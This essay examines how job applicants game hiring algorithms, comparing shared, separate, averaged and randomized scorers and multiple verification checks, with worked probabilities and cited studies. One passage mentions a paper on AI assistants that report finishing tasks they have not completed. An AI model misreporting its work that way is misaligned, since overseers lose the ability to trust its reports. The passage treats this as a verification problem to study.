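*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a whole job market in which firms make honest errors about applicants. When each firm scores applicants separately, an applicant gets a job if her highest score is good enough. If very large errors are rare and there are enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even though each firm's scores are unreliable. But Hedden and Raghavan mention a later result by Peng and Garg that when large errors are more common, good and bad applicants become equally likely to get a job as the number of firms grows.

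Successful gaming has much the same effect as a large error in the applicant's favour. Suppose an applicant has a 5 per cent chance, for each employer, of finding a trick that works on that employer's software. If she applies to five employers, she has a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one trick, and if she applies to 25, the chance is 72 per cent.

Separate scoring does make each trick less useful, because employers with a fixed number of jobs have to raise their pass marks when every applicant gets several chances. Suppose all applicants are equally good, their scores differ only by normally distributed errors, and there are jobs for half of them. Replacing one shared scorer with five independent ones would then raise the pass mark by 1.13 standard deviations of the error. An applicant who was 8 points short under the shared scorer would have a larger gap to close at each employer,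 perhaps larger than the 10 points that gaming can add.

Applicants also gain more from sending extra applications when each employer does its own scoring. This mild form of measure shopping favours people with money. Peng and Garg report that in 2021–22, American college applicants who sent 15 or more applications through a shared online system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

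Hedden and Raghavan consider only what applicants do for themselves and leave out companies that sell ways to game the scoring. If every employer had its own scorer, such a company would have fewer customers for each trick, like a company that coaches pupils for one state's test. Separate scorers may therefore be a better defence than Hedden and Raghavan's discussion suggests, at least against tricks that applicants can't find for themselves and that don't work on other scorers.

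### Tricks that work on every scorer

Like other combined measures, the average gives no protection against a trick that works equally well on all of its parts, and a trick that carries over only partly can also defeat it. Suppose a trick adds 10 points to one score and 2.5 points to each of the other four. It raises the average by 4 points, while improvement raises it by 3. Gaming becomes the better choice once more than an eighth of a trick's effect carries over to each of the other scorers. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's result, no other way of combining the scores would then reward improvement, unless a higher score could count against an applicant. For example, with a quarter of the effect carrying over, an applicant who divided her month among tricks for all five scorers would raise every score by 4 points instead of 3.

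Some transfer seems likely in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan point out that developers often train algorithms on overlapping data and give them the same information about applicants, such as their résumés and LinkedIn profiles. An applicant who exaggerates her experience on her résumé may well raise her score with all of them. Human recruiters also share biases, such as favouring good-looking applicants, so replacing some algorithms with people wouldn't make the scores fully independent.

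The number of scorers matters too. With four, gaming one of them adds 2.5 points to an applicant's average, still less than improvement adds. With three, gaming one adds 3.3 points, which is more than improvement adds, so the remedy in the example fails if two of the five employers stop running their own scorer.

Employers could use the median score instead of the average, as the New York Fed does for the interest rate SOFR. Gaming one scorer would then gain an applicant nothing. But an applicant with three months to prepare could game three scorers and raise her median by 10 points, slightly more than the 9 she would gain from improving. The average is safer against applicants with that much time.

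### Who would run the combined scorer

The combined scorer should also be more accurate, even when nobody is gaming it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 applicants and found that employers hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Separate scoring did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did somewhat worse.

But they aren't sure that combining algorithms is practical. One employer's algorithm might use a personality test, and another's might search applicants' social media. Each source may add so little to the other that nobody running a central scorer would pay for both. The central scorer might then rely mostly on résumés, which are cheap to collect, and lose much of the variety that made averaging safe.

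Competition also gives employers a reason to keep their test results private. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage from a poor shared algorithm, because an employer can profit by finding good applicants whom the algorithm overlooks. Gaming should strengthen this incentive, since a firm with its own test can avoid hiring people who have merely learned to score well on the shared one. But the firm loses that advantage if it shares its results with a combined scorer that its rivals also use, so it would prefer to use everybody else's scores and withhold its own.

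An outside body could run the combined scorer and require employers to contribute. That body alone would then control the scores, and universities that wanted better jobs for their graduates could press it for higher ones, as governments pressed the World Bank over Doing Business. Access to many jobs would also depend on its scores. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, object to such bottlenecks even when the decisions are well founded, because they think people should have several routes to success.

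The combined scorer works only as long as several different measures go into it. So Hedden and Raghavan's argument gives employers a reason to share a score, but not to rely on only one way of assessing people.

### Several checks on the same claim

Employers can also use several measures to check whether a claim is true. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a formula for this, designed for AI assistants that report finishing tasks when they haven't. Suppose an applicant falsely claims to know a programming language, and an employer runs five independent checks, each of which catches 30 per cent of false claims. If one failed check is enough to reject her, she gets through with a probability of

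0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

Su shows that undetected lies, as a share of all claims, can't exceed this product of the checks' miss rates. Their share of accepted claims can be much higher. If 90 out of 100 applicants lie and the 10 honest ones all pass, about 15 liars also pass, so 60 per cent of the applicants who pass are liars.

The checks may also deter applicants from lying. With one check that catches 30 per cent of lies, lying is worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught is more than 2.3 times what the job is worth to the applicant. With five such independent checks, a penalty of about a fifth of the job's value is enough. The penalty may be smaller than that if an applicant who is caught only has to apply somewhere else the next week.

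Extra checks reject more honest applicants. If each check wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, five independent checks together reject 23 per cent.

The checks give less protection when their results are correlated. For example, all five might be phone calls to referees the applicant chose, and a friend who lies for her in one call will probably lie in the others. If the checks always succeed or fail together, five are no better than one, and 70 per cent of false claims get through. The table also covers cases in between, using the simple assumption that all the checks share one result some of the time and are independent the rest of the time.

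| Correlation between checks | Two checks | Five checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 43% | 36% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The figures are the share of false claims that get past every check. With a correlation of 0.5, an employer would still miss 35 per cent of them however many checks it added. It would do better to replace one of the phone calls with a short programming test.

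Su acknowledges that the formula fails if whoever makes the claim can influence which check it faces. The paper's simulation hardly tests the formula. When Su replaced a review based on several metrics with one based on success alone, the gaming rate rose only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent, but the extra metrics included speed and cost, which don't reveal whether a claim is false.

### Secrecy

An employer could refuse to tell applicants how it scores them. Manheim thinks that people who know the goal but not the measure may pursue the goal itself, since that is their best guess at what will earn the reward. But the secret is hard to keep, because applicants can compare who got jobs and who didn't, and a manager whose bonus depends on the scores may pass on what he knows. Manheim therefore considers secrecy most useful for a measure that changes after each use, like an exam with new questions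 each year.

A scoring rule that only some applicants know can be worse than a published one, which everyone could game. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that this gives insiders an advantage over outsiders. If the children of current employees know that the software looks for certain phrases, they can use them, but an equally good applicant from elsewhere won't know to.

Applicants also find it harder to challenge a decision when they don't know how the employer made it. An applicant in Behm's position couldn't show that an algorithm had counted a mental health condition against them unless someone disclosed what the algorithm measured.

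### Leaving the measure to chance

The keeper of a measure can publish several measures and choose at random which one will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted civil service candidates not to know which parts of a subject would be tested, so that they would have to learn all of it.

In their model, an employee has two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer wants effort on both. Under any published set of simple payment rules, some employees will neglect the harder task. So the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns the higher rate. An employee who dislikes risk will then put effort into both as insurance.

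The employee divides effort more evenly between the two tasks when more depends on the toss. Suppose the harder task takes 10 per cent more effort, and the employee's total burden of effort stays the same. By their formula, cutting the lower rate from half the higher rate to zero shrinks the difference in effort between the tasks to about a ninth of its previous size. But this makes the gamble bigger, so the employee will want higher pay to accept it.

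Ederer and colleagues find that the benefits of the coin toss outweigh this drawback when employees only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the employer can measure their work precisely. A published rule is better if employees don't mind risk much, if the employer already knows which task they prefer, or if balanced effort isn't very valuable.

Choosing a scorer at random may not work well for job applicants. Suppose each of the five employers draws one of the five scorers at random for every application. Gaming one scorer adds 2 points on average and improvement adds 3, the same as with averaging. But the applicant who is 8 points short would still fail after a month of improvement, while gaming one scorer gives her a one in five chance at each employer. If the employers draw separately, she has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once. Random choice discourages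 gaming by people who have something to lose, but she risks nothing by gaming because she would fail anyway.

A keeper could also wait until the results are in before deciding how much each measure counts. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and his co-authors found that this encourages balanced effort even more than the coin toss, because the employer will tend to pay less for whichever task the employee has favoured. Manheim sees the same advantage, but warns that people may see the process as unfair and that the keeper may abuse its discretion. Djankov's treatment of Azerbaijan at the World Bank raised the same suspicion.

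Using several published measures avoids most of these complaints, though Manheim notes that the keeper has to work out how people could game each one. A complicated combination of measures can also confuse honest people about what to aim for.

Manheim suggests reducing the scope for corruption by fixing the random procedure in advance. A ministry could publish five measures of wellbeing in January and hold a public lottery in December to decide which one will determine towns' funding. Nobody could then accuse it of picking the measure that favored its friends. But a town that had improved on four of the five could still lose funding because the lottery picked the fifth.
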